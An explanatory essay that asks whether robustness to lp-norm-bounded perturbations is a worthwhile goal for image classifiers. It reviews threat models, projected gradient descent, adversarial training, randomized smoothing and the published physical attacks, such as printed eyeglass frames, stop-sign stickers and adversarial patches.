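# Is robustness to lp-bounded perturbations a useful goal when physical attacks are diverse and hard to list?

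## Threat models, norm balls and physical attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a machine learning model err. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An attacker who knows such a classifier can usually make it misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly, using changes too small for people to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies this as an evasion attack, which alters the inputs to a trained model, rather than a poisoning attack, which corrupts the model's training.

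In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt a broad definition of adversarial examples that depends only on the attacker's intention, so the change need not be small. They observe that much of the literature narrowed this definition to small changes to a correctly classified image. The narrower definition made robustness measurable, but left open how much a defence against small changes helps when an attacker alters the object in front of the camera.

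### What a threat model fixes

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The attacker's knowledge can range from complete access to the model and its defence (the white-box setting) to no access at all. White-box testing has become the norm because it permits the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). It also follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography under which the enemy is assumed to know the mechanism. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense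 of Security* (2018), the attacker in any compelling threat model must at least know the architecture and the training algorithm and be able to query the model.

The hard part of a threat model is specifying what the attacker may change. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers by how much freedom they have over the input. The most constrained must make changes that nobody can detect. Others may change a given picture in any way that preserves its content. Some don't have to start from a given picture and may submit anything that looks unsuspicious, or anything that carries a certain payload, such as an advertisement. Others face no constraint. In one of their examples, a face-recognition system should keep a group of people out of a building. These people can use any disguise, as long as the guards see an ordinary, mostly uncovered face.

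An input's perturbation set contains every altered version of that input that the threat model allows. For the banned visitors, it contains every photograph of every plausible disguise. No formula describes this set, and no program can reliably check whether a given picture belongs to it.

### Norm balls

A norm supplies a set that a computer can handle. To a classifier an image x is a list of d numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and an alteration δ is another list of the same length. Three measures of the size of δ dominate the literature:

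- The l0 norm counts the altered values: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of positions i with δᵢ ≠ 0. (Strictly it is no norm, since doubling δ leaves it unchanged.)
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).
- The l∞ norm is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

The lp norm of a perturbation δ is ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). The l2 norm is the case p = 2, and the l∞ norm is the limit as p goes to infinity. The norm ball of radius ε around an input x contains every x + δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

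The choice of p greatly affects which perturbations are allowed. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an l2 bound of 1.0 allows a change of the full 255 levels in one pixel, 25 levels in 100 pixels or 8 levels in 1,000 pixels, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. An l∞ bound of 8 levels allows every value to change by 8 levels at once. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, that change has an l2 norm of about 12 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

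Using a norm ball as the perturbation set assumes that the true class is the same throughout the ball, so ε has to be small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture uniformly grey, which fools any classifier.

### Robust training and projected gradient descent

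Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the worst loss the attacker can cause:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label, S is the set of allowed changes, and E is the expectation over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. If the maximum loss for an image is small enough, no allowed change can make the model misclassify it.

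Computing the inner maximum exactly is intractable for large networks, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an l∞ ball it works like this:

1. Start at a random point inside the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
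4. If the result has left the ball, bring it back by clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value.
5. Repeat from the gradient step a set number of times.

The update is xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sgn(∇L(xₜ))). The l2 version replaces the sign with the gradient scaled to length 1, and if the perturbation δ is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single sign step of size ε.

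The evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum is empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

In adversarial training, the trainer runs PGD against the current model on each batch of training images, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with an l∞ bound of 8 levels, the 2017 model classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture trained without attacks reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so adversarial training reduced that accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.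 Networks trained on FGSM examples at large ε overfitted to the narrow range of examples that FGSM generates and had no robustness to PGD.

### Adaptive attacks

The 45.8% is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It is an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger search might find changes that PGD missed. Some defences inflate robust accuracy without their designers noticing, by distorting the model's gradients so that PGD fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. An attacker could find them by using a different loss function or reconstructing the gradients from queries.

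This is why evaluations need adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Defences have a poor record against such attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* demonstrated attacks on seven defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then circumvented thirteen more from leading conferences, although their designers had already attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that such testing cannot be automated.

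Adversarial training is one of the few defenses that have withstood attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, but adds that it scales poorly with model size, lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and does not transfer across threat models. For physical attacks, the failure to transfer is the most serious of these limitations.

### Randomized smoothing

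A certificate escapes the contest between defences and attacks, because it proves that no change in the perturbation set alters the prediction for a given input. Randomized smoothing is the method that made such proofs feasible for large image classifiers. It starts from any base classifier, usually one trained on noisy images, and proceeds as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy.
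2. Classify all the copies and take the most frequent label as the prediction.
3. From the counts, compute a lower bound p₁ on the probability of that label under noise and an upper bound p₂ on the probability of any other.
4. Certify the prediction within the l2 radius R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

A small shift of the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes cannot change. To find the radius R, Cohen and colleagues work out the worst base classifier consistent with the observed frequencies. Its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift, and R is the size of the shift at which its vote would flip. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, R is about 1.16.

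The certificate takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs. This left at most a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was wrong. Prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. Their best models certified the correct label for 49% of the test images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the radii that smoothing certifies are typically smaller than even imperceptible perturbations.

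Cohen and colleagues also prove that if all we know about the base classifier is its label frequencies under Gaussian noise, the largest set of perturbations we can certify is an l2 ball. The ball therefore follows from the choice of noise, not from studying what attackers do.

### Physical attacks and their simulations

In a physical attack, the attacker changes the object, the scene, the light or the camera rather than the image file. Well-known examples are printed eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition, stickers on stop signs, and printed patches that cause a classifier to mislabel whatever object carries them. Staging such attacks for every test would be slow, so researchers often paste the frames or stickers into digital images. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, use "physically realizable attack" to mean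 a digital simulation of a change that someone could make in the world. They also use the term interchangeably with "physical attack", which is harmless in their paper but can mislead a reader who wants to know whether an attack was carried out physically.

A simulated sticker attack can be stronger than a physical one. The attacker sets every pixel under the simulated sticker exactly and only has to fool the model on one known photograph. A printed sticker is limited by what the printer can reproduce and has to work from several distances and angles and in changing light, which rules out some designs that would work in simulation. Wu and colleagues therefore treat accuracy under the simulated attack as a lower bound on accuracy under the physical one.

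*Three Paper Thursday*, Shepherd's blog review of physical attacks, describes an experiment in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. A significant percentage still fooled the classifier. An attacker in the street may also face an unfamiliar model. For example, altered stop signs that had fooled two sign classifiers had a targeted success rate of zero against two standard object detectors from 2017.

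But the lower bound covers only the attack that someone simulated, at the size and position they chose, and it assumes that their search came near the worst case. A model that scores well against simulated eyeglass frames may still fail against a coloured lens or a lamp.

### Four senses of "useful"

People who call norm-bounded robustness useful or useless may mean any of four things, and evidence about one often does little to settle the others.

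In the most demanding sense, lp robustness is useful if it provides a security guarantee that an attacker of the stated kind cannot fool this model on this input. A smoothing certificate provides this guarantee with high probability, while adversarial training gives only evidence of it. Either way, the guarantee is useful only if real attackers stay inside the norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes and found no compelling case. A driver who wants to avoid camera fines, for instance, doesn't need an undetectable change and can coat the number plate with a spray that overexposes the photograph.

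Norm-bounded robustness might instead be useful as one component of a defence. Classifiers are usually part of larger systems that include human guards or extra sensors. Apple's face unlock, an example from the same paper, checks a depth map and a heat image of the face as well as its picture. The robust classifier would then not need to stop every attack, only to make the whole system harder to beat, even after accounting for its lower accuracy on ordinary images. People disagree about how to count that loss, including the paper's five authors. According to the main text, a defence that raises the error rate on ordinary images should count as making a system less secure, because an attacker can submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five, disagrees in a separate passage. He argues that security also depends on how easily an attacker can find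 an error and repeat it, and that designers should weigh errors on ordinary images against errors under attack according to the conditions they expect in deployment.

A third claim is that robustness in the ball predicts robustness to other changes, and so can serve as a proxy for it. Carlini and colleagues hold a one-sided version of this claim. They say that robustness to norm-bounded changes does not imply robustness in more realistic threat models, but that a lack of it almost certainly implies a lack of robustness there too. The second part is plausible when the realistic attacker can make every change the norm-bounded one can, but an attacker with a sticker can't. They can change a few hundred pixels completely but can't shift every pixel by 3 levels, so a model's failure inside an l∞ ball does not by itself show that a sticker will defeat it. Researchers therefore need experiments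 to find out whether the proxy works for physical attacks, and the answer may vary by field. Wu and colleagues cite work on malware detection in which norm-based training did help against realizable attacks.

Finally, the norm ball can serve as a research test problem. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally intended it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would generalise. Carlini and colleagues defend it on similar grounds as "a useful exercise", since exact rules make claims testable. They also name purposes that involve no attacker, such as finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas a deliberate search may find it directly. The value of a test problem depends on what researchers can apply elsewhere. In Gilmer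 and colleagues' judgement, models trained on norm balls had not generalised to other threat models by 2018. The training objective is easier to reuse, because S in the formula can be any set of changes that a program can search.

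## What a norm ball covers and what it leaves out

The case against norm-bounded robustness as a security goal has three premises:

1. A robustness goal is useful only if it covers the attacks that are likely to happen.
2. Physical attackers do not keep their changes inside a norm ball.
3. Robustness inside the ball does not carry over to changes outside it.

If all three premises are true, a defender who worries about stickers and disguises gains nothing from a model that withstands small pixel changes. Testing whether robustness carries over requires training a model on perturbations inside the ball and attacking it with a different kind. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) gives one reason to doubt that it does, since models hardened against l∞ perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and translations. The other two premises depend on how large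 physical changes are in pixel terms and on what attackers want.

No defence covers everything a physical attacker might do, but a partial defence still helps if it removes the attacker's easiest option, as a lock on the front door does when the windows are high up. Requiring the perturbation set to cover every physical attack is therefore too strict. A more defensible requirement is that the set contain something attackers would otherwise use. The case against the norm ball then depends on how far physical attacks lie from it, and on whether attackers lose anything when a defender blocks the perturbations inside it.

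### The size of a sticker

A CIFAR-10 image is in colour and measures 32 × 32 pixels, so it has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 values. A sticker of 7 × 7 pixels covers 4.8% of the image and alters 147 values. If it shifts each of those values by 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, as when mid-grey turns black or white, its l∞ size is 0.5, about 16 times the usual bound of 8/255. Its l2 size is √(147 × 0.5²) ≈ 6.1, whereas noise that moves every value in the image by 8/255 has an l2 size of only √(3,072 × (8/255)²) ≈ 1.7.

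Geometric changes can move an image even further from the original in lp distance. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives the distances for two CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse, after slight rotations and shifts. These changes led a network to label the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck, although a person still sees the same dog and horse.

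| Change to a 32 × 32 colour image | Values altered (l0) | l2 size | l∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 8/255 on every value | 3,072 | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| 7 × 7 sticker, each value shifted by 0.5 | 147 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Slight rotation and shift (Sharif and colleagues) | at least 3,010 | at least 15.8 | at least 0.87 |
| Largest possible change | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1 |

Of the three norms in the table, only l0 makes the sticker a smaller change than the noise. An l0 ball of 147 values contains every 7 × 7 sticker at every position, and Gilmer and colleagues grant that the well-known stickers on stop signs fit the usual norm-based rules if one counts them as small in l0. But the ball also contains every scattering of 147 altered values across the picture, which no single sticker can produce, and it excludes a slight turn of the camera, which alters nearly every value. A defender using this ball would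 work on robustness to changes that nobody can make in the street and still not cover one that happens by accident.

Arithmetic is enough to show that sticker attacks fall outside the usual l∞ and l2 balls. Even ordinary variation can take an image outside the l∞ ball of 8 levels, for example when a camera records one patch of the scene 9 levels brighter. Some attacks also have no obvious size. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* lists fake eyeglasses, adversarial stickers and 3D-printed objects as attacks that are difficult even to specify mathematically.

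### What attackers would lose

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real attack that required an undetectable change. They went through the scenarios that other researchers had offered as motivation and asked what a determined attacker would do instead. An attacker can make a self-driving car miss a stop sign by putting a bag over the sign or knocking it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens. At a checkpoint with a guard, an impostor would rather wear a good prosthetic disguise, which also deceives the guard, than a pair of glasses that deceives only the software. Pirates can get a boxing match past a copyright filter by cropping the picture or re-filming a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate the altered video.

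Subtlety can help such attackers by giving them deniability or letting them use the same trick for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one, so a defence that covers only the norm ball does little to hinder them.

This was an informal search. Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches and allow that a realistic case may still emerge. A knocked-over stop sign also defeats a classifier trained on stickers just as thoroughly as one trained on noise, so that example gives no reason to prefer stickers as a research target. The examples that count specifically against the norm ball are those in which the attacker has to keep the content recognisable, as the pirates do, or look ordinary to a guard. Such attackers can make many different changes, very few of which lie inside a norm ball.

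Gilmer and colleagues illustrated this with a small experiment on a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model withstands l∞ changes of up to 0.3, and other researchers had tried many times to break it within that limit and failed. The new attack altered only the background, leaving the digit and a two-pixel margin around it unchanged. Every digit stayed legible, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. The images with altered backgrounds were so far from the originals, in every norm, that a ball large enough to include them would also have included images of other digits.

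### What people notice

A defender of the norm ball can reply that some attackers do have to get their images past a person who might raise the alarm, and that the ball represents the changes this person would overlook. Sen, Zhu and colleagues tested that assumption in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019). Of 32 papers they surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed, without giving evidence, that pixel norms match human perception well.

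The experiment used data from 42 of the 68 people recruited online, those who passed every attention check. Participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. For each photograph and each of ten kinds of perturbation, they pressed a key to strengthen the perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. If people judged differences by some norm, the just-noticeable perturbations of a photograph would all have roughly the same size in that norm.

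The perturbations had very different sizes. For the panda, the median l1 size (the sum of all the absolute changes) was about 1.07 million brightness levels when the perturbation followed the direction of an FGSM attack and about 8,900 when it consisted of 96 scattered dots. For the cat, people noticed a small rectangle at a median l∞ size of 35 levels and a large one at 12.

The lp size of a perturbation does not depend on where in the image the change occurs, but position can affect how easily people notice it. Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in the cat photograph, either at random positions or around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at a shift of 62 levels and the change around the eyes at 37. A perturbation that moves s values by the same amount a has lp size a · s^(1/p), so two such perturbations with the same s have the same size exactly when a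 is the same, whatever p is. No choice of p can therefore explain the gap.

Of the measures in the study, the 3-norm came closest to human judgement. Three alternatives to pixel norms did not fit well either: earth mover's distance, an image-quality score called structural similarity (SSIM), and distances computed inside a neural network. The evidence comes from only three photographs. Participants could also flip back to the original, which a guard or a driver usually cannot do. Being able to compare probably makes the norm ball look like a better model of physical attacks than it is, since a person who has never seen the unaltered object is likely to overlook much larger changes.

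### Why a larger ball is no cure

Raising ε until the ball contains the sticker also brings in pictures whose true class has changed, because the ball grows in every direction. The sticker has an l∞ size of 0.5, and an ε that large lets an attacker turn any picture uniformly grey.

User studies by Sharif and colleagues show that norm balls have problems even with small images. In the studies, 399 people labelled images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to mislead only a network, and a third saw images altered by about the same distance but meant to mislead people as well. The percentages are the participants' average accuracy.

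| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to mislead the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, MNIST | 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The l0 and l2 sizes here are almost the same as the sticker's, which covers 4.8% of the pixels and has an l2 size of 6.1. An l2 ball just large enough to contain the sticker is therefore large enough to contain pictures that people often misread. It is less certain that the l0 result applies to photographs, because a team member edited the digits by hand, and a few strokes change a digit more easily than a photograph. The l∞ bound of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, so the study does not show that the usual ball contains such pictures. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower thresholds might be safe, but point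 out that attacks on networks might then fail too.

Some norms separate classes better than others. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows an MNIST 3 and an MNIST 7 that differ in only 63 pixels. In its examples, a digit from another class is closer in the l0, l1 and l2 norms than a noisy copy of the same digit. An l∞ bound avoids this while still allowing changes that are fairly large in the other norms. The sticker also exceeds the l∞ bound by the widest margin. Its l∞ size is 16 times the usual limit, while its l2 size is 3.5 times that of noise at that limit.

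When a ball contains pictures of more than one class, a model that gives one answer throughout the ball must be wrong about some of them. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call these errors invariance-based adversarial examples in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. The attacker changes what the picture shows without changing the model's answer. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust in a ball of any size, but it is useless. A less trivial example is a digit classifier that first turns each pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. This step removes most small changes, so the classifier is very robust in l∞. But it can also turn a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to people into the same black-and-white image.

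Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turn this into a general argument. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives the image x a different true class. Whenever a norm fails to match human judgement, there are images x for which some harmless change is larger than ε*(x). The defender then has two options:

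- With ε at or below ε*(x), the harmless change may lie outside the ball, and the model may fail on it.
- With ε above ε*(x), the ball contains a picture of another class, and a model that is robust throughout the ball misclassifies it.

A sticker can easily move an image outside the norm ball without changing its true class. Switching to a better distance measure is not an easy fix. If a measure always placed an image nearer to images of its own class than to images of any other class, the nearest labelled example would always give the correct class. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task itself.

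The experiments in the paper by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues used MNIST, because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models that were robust in balls of appreciable size. The automated attack works as follows:

1. Take a test digit and search the training images of other classes for the nearest one, allowing small rotations and shifts.
2. Alter the test digit so that it resembles this image, as far as the bound on the norm permits.
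3. Show the result to people, and count a success if at least 70% of them agree on a new label.

Of 100 digits altered under the l0 norm, 55 passed this test, with an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels changed. Under l∞, 21% passed at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand within the 0.4 bound, and 88% of these passed.

They then tried the altered digits on a model proven to classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly under every l∞ change of up to 0.4. On the hand-edited digits, which stay within that bound, its labels matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's label stays the same, and the right label had changed in most of these pictures. On the automatically generated examples at ε = 0.3 that people had relabeled, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time and an l∞-trained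 one never did. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

How far this extends beyond digits is less certain. In an ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an l2 change of 19, and random noise of the same size is barely visible. Any dataset with small objects has this problem, because covering the object takes only a small l2 change. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues suspect that models trained at an l∞ bound of 32/255 already ignore changes that matter. They present no such evidence for 8/255, although on MNIST even training at bounds below 0.1 made models more vulnerable to invariance-based attacks. These findings limit how large ε can usefully be, and for l∞ the limit is well below the change a sticker makes to the pixels it covers. The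 findings are weaker evidence against the small balls that most researchers use.

### Proposed replacements for the norm

Researchers have been looking for a better measure for years. SSIM, an image-quality score, can rate similar images as different and different images as similar. Sharif and colleagues report a score of only 0.36 out of 1 for the horse and its slightly rotated copy. Two portraits with different faces, an actress's and an actor's, scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for a portrait and its noisy copy. Measures that neural networks learn from human judgements do better on ordinary images, but they are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attack.

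Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, make the direction of a change matter as well as its size. Their measure, projected displacement, uses the training data to find out which directions are dangerous for a given image x. For each other class it selects 50 representative training images, and it treats the straight line from x to each of these images x̃ as an unsafe direction. The threat of a perturbation δ is

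d(x, δ) = max over x̃ of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ · ‖x̃ − x‖₂) ]

where u is the vector of length 1 that points from x to x̃, and ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves x in that direction. A change that carries x halfway to a picture of another class has a threat of at least 1. One example starts from a photograph of a rose hip and applies four changes with the same l∞ size, 240/255. Extra colour saturation has a threat of 0.38, Gaussian noise 0.82 and motion blur 1.30, while a change that turns the photograph into a picture of another class has 3.16.

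A rough calculation suggests that this measure would treat stickers as small changes. Suppose that a picture x̃ of another class differs from x by 0.25 at each of the 3,072 values. A 7 × 7 sticker that shifts its 147 values by 0.5 towards x̃ has a threat of about 0.19 in that direction. Noise that shifts every value by 8/255 towards x̃ has a threat of about 0.25, so the sticker now counts as the smaller change. Real pictures differ unevenly, and a sticker placed where the two classes differ most would have a higher threat.

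The perturbation sets are convex, and standard gradient attacks need only an extra projection step to search them. But a model doesn't resist an attack just because the set contains it, and robustness is much harder to achieve over a set that contains both stickers and heavy noise. The measure also has the difficulty that Tramèr and colleagues identified, because its exact version requires knowing the true class boundaries and the practical version estimates them from a sample of training images.

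ℓp norms remain the default. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that researchers still mostly set p to 1, 2 or infinity without examining the choice. In their experiments, values between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few pixels and keeping the perturbation smooth. This may help an attacker stay inconspicuous, but no ℓp norm depends on where in the image the change is.

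### Whether the ball has to come first

Many people who work with norm balls accept all this and defend them on other grounds. Goodfellow points out that norms are convenient to implement and to study mathematically. Muthukumar and colleagues want to replace the norm but still call it a natural starting point, since it is easy to evaluate and project onto. Jacobsen and colleagues describe robustness in the ball as "a useful benchmark task". As long as ε is small, every altered image also keeps the label of the original, so a researcher can test any number of them without asking people what they show. A norm ball also provides the exact definition of the perturbation set that a certificate requires, which a phrase like "any plausible disguise" does not.

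The ball makes defences less comparable than claimed, because published scores depend on the attacks used to measure them. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences whose scores fell under later attacks. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post on their paper, uses this to argue against solving the toy problem first, since attacks give only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. That is a fair complaint about attack-based scores, but it does not apply to certificates, and it would apply equally to attack-based scores for stickers.

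Robustness within the ball is also still an unsolved problem. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their robust accuracy under lp bounds. According to Muthukumar and colleagues, progress on it has levelled off in recent years, and more data, larger models and more computing power might not be enough to close the gap. They add that perfect robust accuracy under an lp bound may be neither achievable nor desirable, because some pictures in the ball really have changed class.

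Many people conclude that it makes no sense to move on from norm balls while models still fail on changes of 8 levels, since such models can hardly handle stickers. This follows only if the wider set of changes contains the norm ball. In that case, a more powerful attacker can mimic a weaker one, as Gilmer and colleagues remark, so a model that fails inside the ball also fails on the wider set.

A sticker cannot change every pixel, so the set of sticker perturbations does not contain the l∞ ball, and a model could in principle resist stickers without resisting noise. For example, a classifier could label many fragments of an image and return the most common label. A small sticker touches only a few fragments, while faint noise reaches all of them. A coloured film over the lens changes every pixel, but the attacker cannot choose the 3,072 pixel values independently, so the set of film perturbations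 does not contain the ball either.

The containment does hold for the most ambitious goal, robustness to every change that preserves the content of the picture. Those changes include a small enough norm ball, so anyone who pursues the goal must eventually achieve robustness within the ball. The containment also holds when an attacker can submit an image file directly, and can therefore use either a sticker or noise. When attackers can reach only the scene in front of the camera, robustness within the ball is optional, and the reason to pursue it is that training for it may teach models something useful elsewhere.

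## The range of physical attacks and why it is hard to list

An attacker who can reach only the scene in front of the camera cannot set individual pixel values, but can change almost everything that determines them. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that add an object, cover a whole surface, exploit the viewing angle, shine a light, put dots on the lens, disturb the sensor or display written instructions. Three early attacks became the standard examples, and all three add an object.

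### Eyeglasses, stickers and patches

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned fronts for eyeglass frames and wore them to try to fool face-recognition networks whose internals they knew. They tried to make the networks identify the wearer as anyone else (dodging) or as one chosen person (impersonation).

Three of the researchers wore the glasses indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera, to test one network trained on 10 people and another trained on 143. Every wearer dodged both networks in at least 80% of the photographs, though one needed larger frames to dodge the smaller network. The standard frames, which cover about 6% of the image, never worked for him against that network, perhaps because he was the only one of the three who wore glasses in its training photographs. Frames covering 10% of the image worked 80% of the time. Impersonation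 was less reliable. Four of the six attempts succeeded in about 88% of the photographs or more. The other two succeeded in about 16%, and never when the network had to reach a minimum confidence before naming anyone.

The same paper's measurements show why an attacker with a printer has little use for a tiny change. In simulation, changes to the whole face fooled a third network, trained on 2,622 celebrities, every time while moving the average pixel by only 1.7 brightness levels. But printing and scanning a pattern moved the average pixel by 22.9 levels, almost three times the usual l∞ bound of 8. Sharif and colleagues therefore considered an invisible physical attack far from practical, though Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio showed with printed images that it is possible.

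Road signs are a harder target because the camera moves. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier of 17 US sign types label it as a 45 mph speed limit. The classifier did so from all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the stationary tests, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph. Another set of stickers succeeded against a second classifier from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

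The attacker had considerable advantages in the tests that produced these figures. The researchers had built both classifiers, so they knew them completely, and they cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it. With a less exact crop, the stickers produced the intended label only 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other, although the classifiers still mislabeled the sign in at least 90% of cases. A car also has to find the sign in the scene before classifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that the stickers would work on systems that do this, and Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of the stickers did work on them.

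Glasses and stop-sign stickers have to be on the object the attacker wants the model to misread. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) removed this requirement with a printed sticker that works almost anywhere in view. A network that classified a banana on a table correctly with 97% confidence classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence when the sticker was placed beside the banana. The attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance, so one person could design a patch and others could download and print it.

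The patch worked much better than a picture of a real toaster. It also worked on a third-party phone app that the researchers had not designed it for, but only when it filled a large part of the image. Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits the rule that each image gets a single label, which forces the network to choose the most conspicuous item. A system that labels each object separately might just report a toaster next to a banana.

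### Surfaces, angles, light, lenses and sensors

An attacker may cover the whole object instead of part of it. In the same road-sign study, a printed poster over the entire face of the stop sign fooled the first classifier in every stationary image and every sampled frame. Adversarial clothes are similar, since they can cover most of a person's body.

A change in pose or viewpoint can fool a network without any added material. In simulation, a network classified a slightly rotated dog as a cat. Viewing angle also mattered in the tests on physical road signs, where one set of stickers imitating graffiti fooled the classifier from only two thirds of the positions. At five feet, the network classified this sign as a stop sign from straight ahead, a speed limit sign from 30 degrees, a yield sign from 45 degrees and a stop sign again from 60 degrees.

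Attacks that use light leave nothing behind on the object. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes an attack on face recognition that uses infrared light, which a camera records but people nearby cannot see. In over 70% of cases in a large dataset, a search found a misleading pattern that infrared could produce. This figure measures how often a workable attack exists, and someone wearing the device may succeed less often. Other attacks block light to cast shadows. The survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022, since extended to 2025) lists a 2022 shadow attack on traffic signs.

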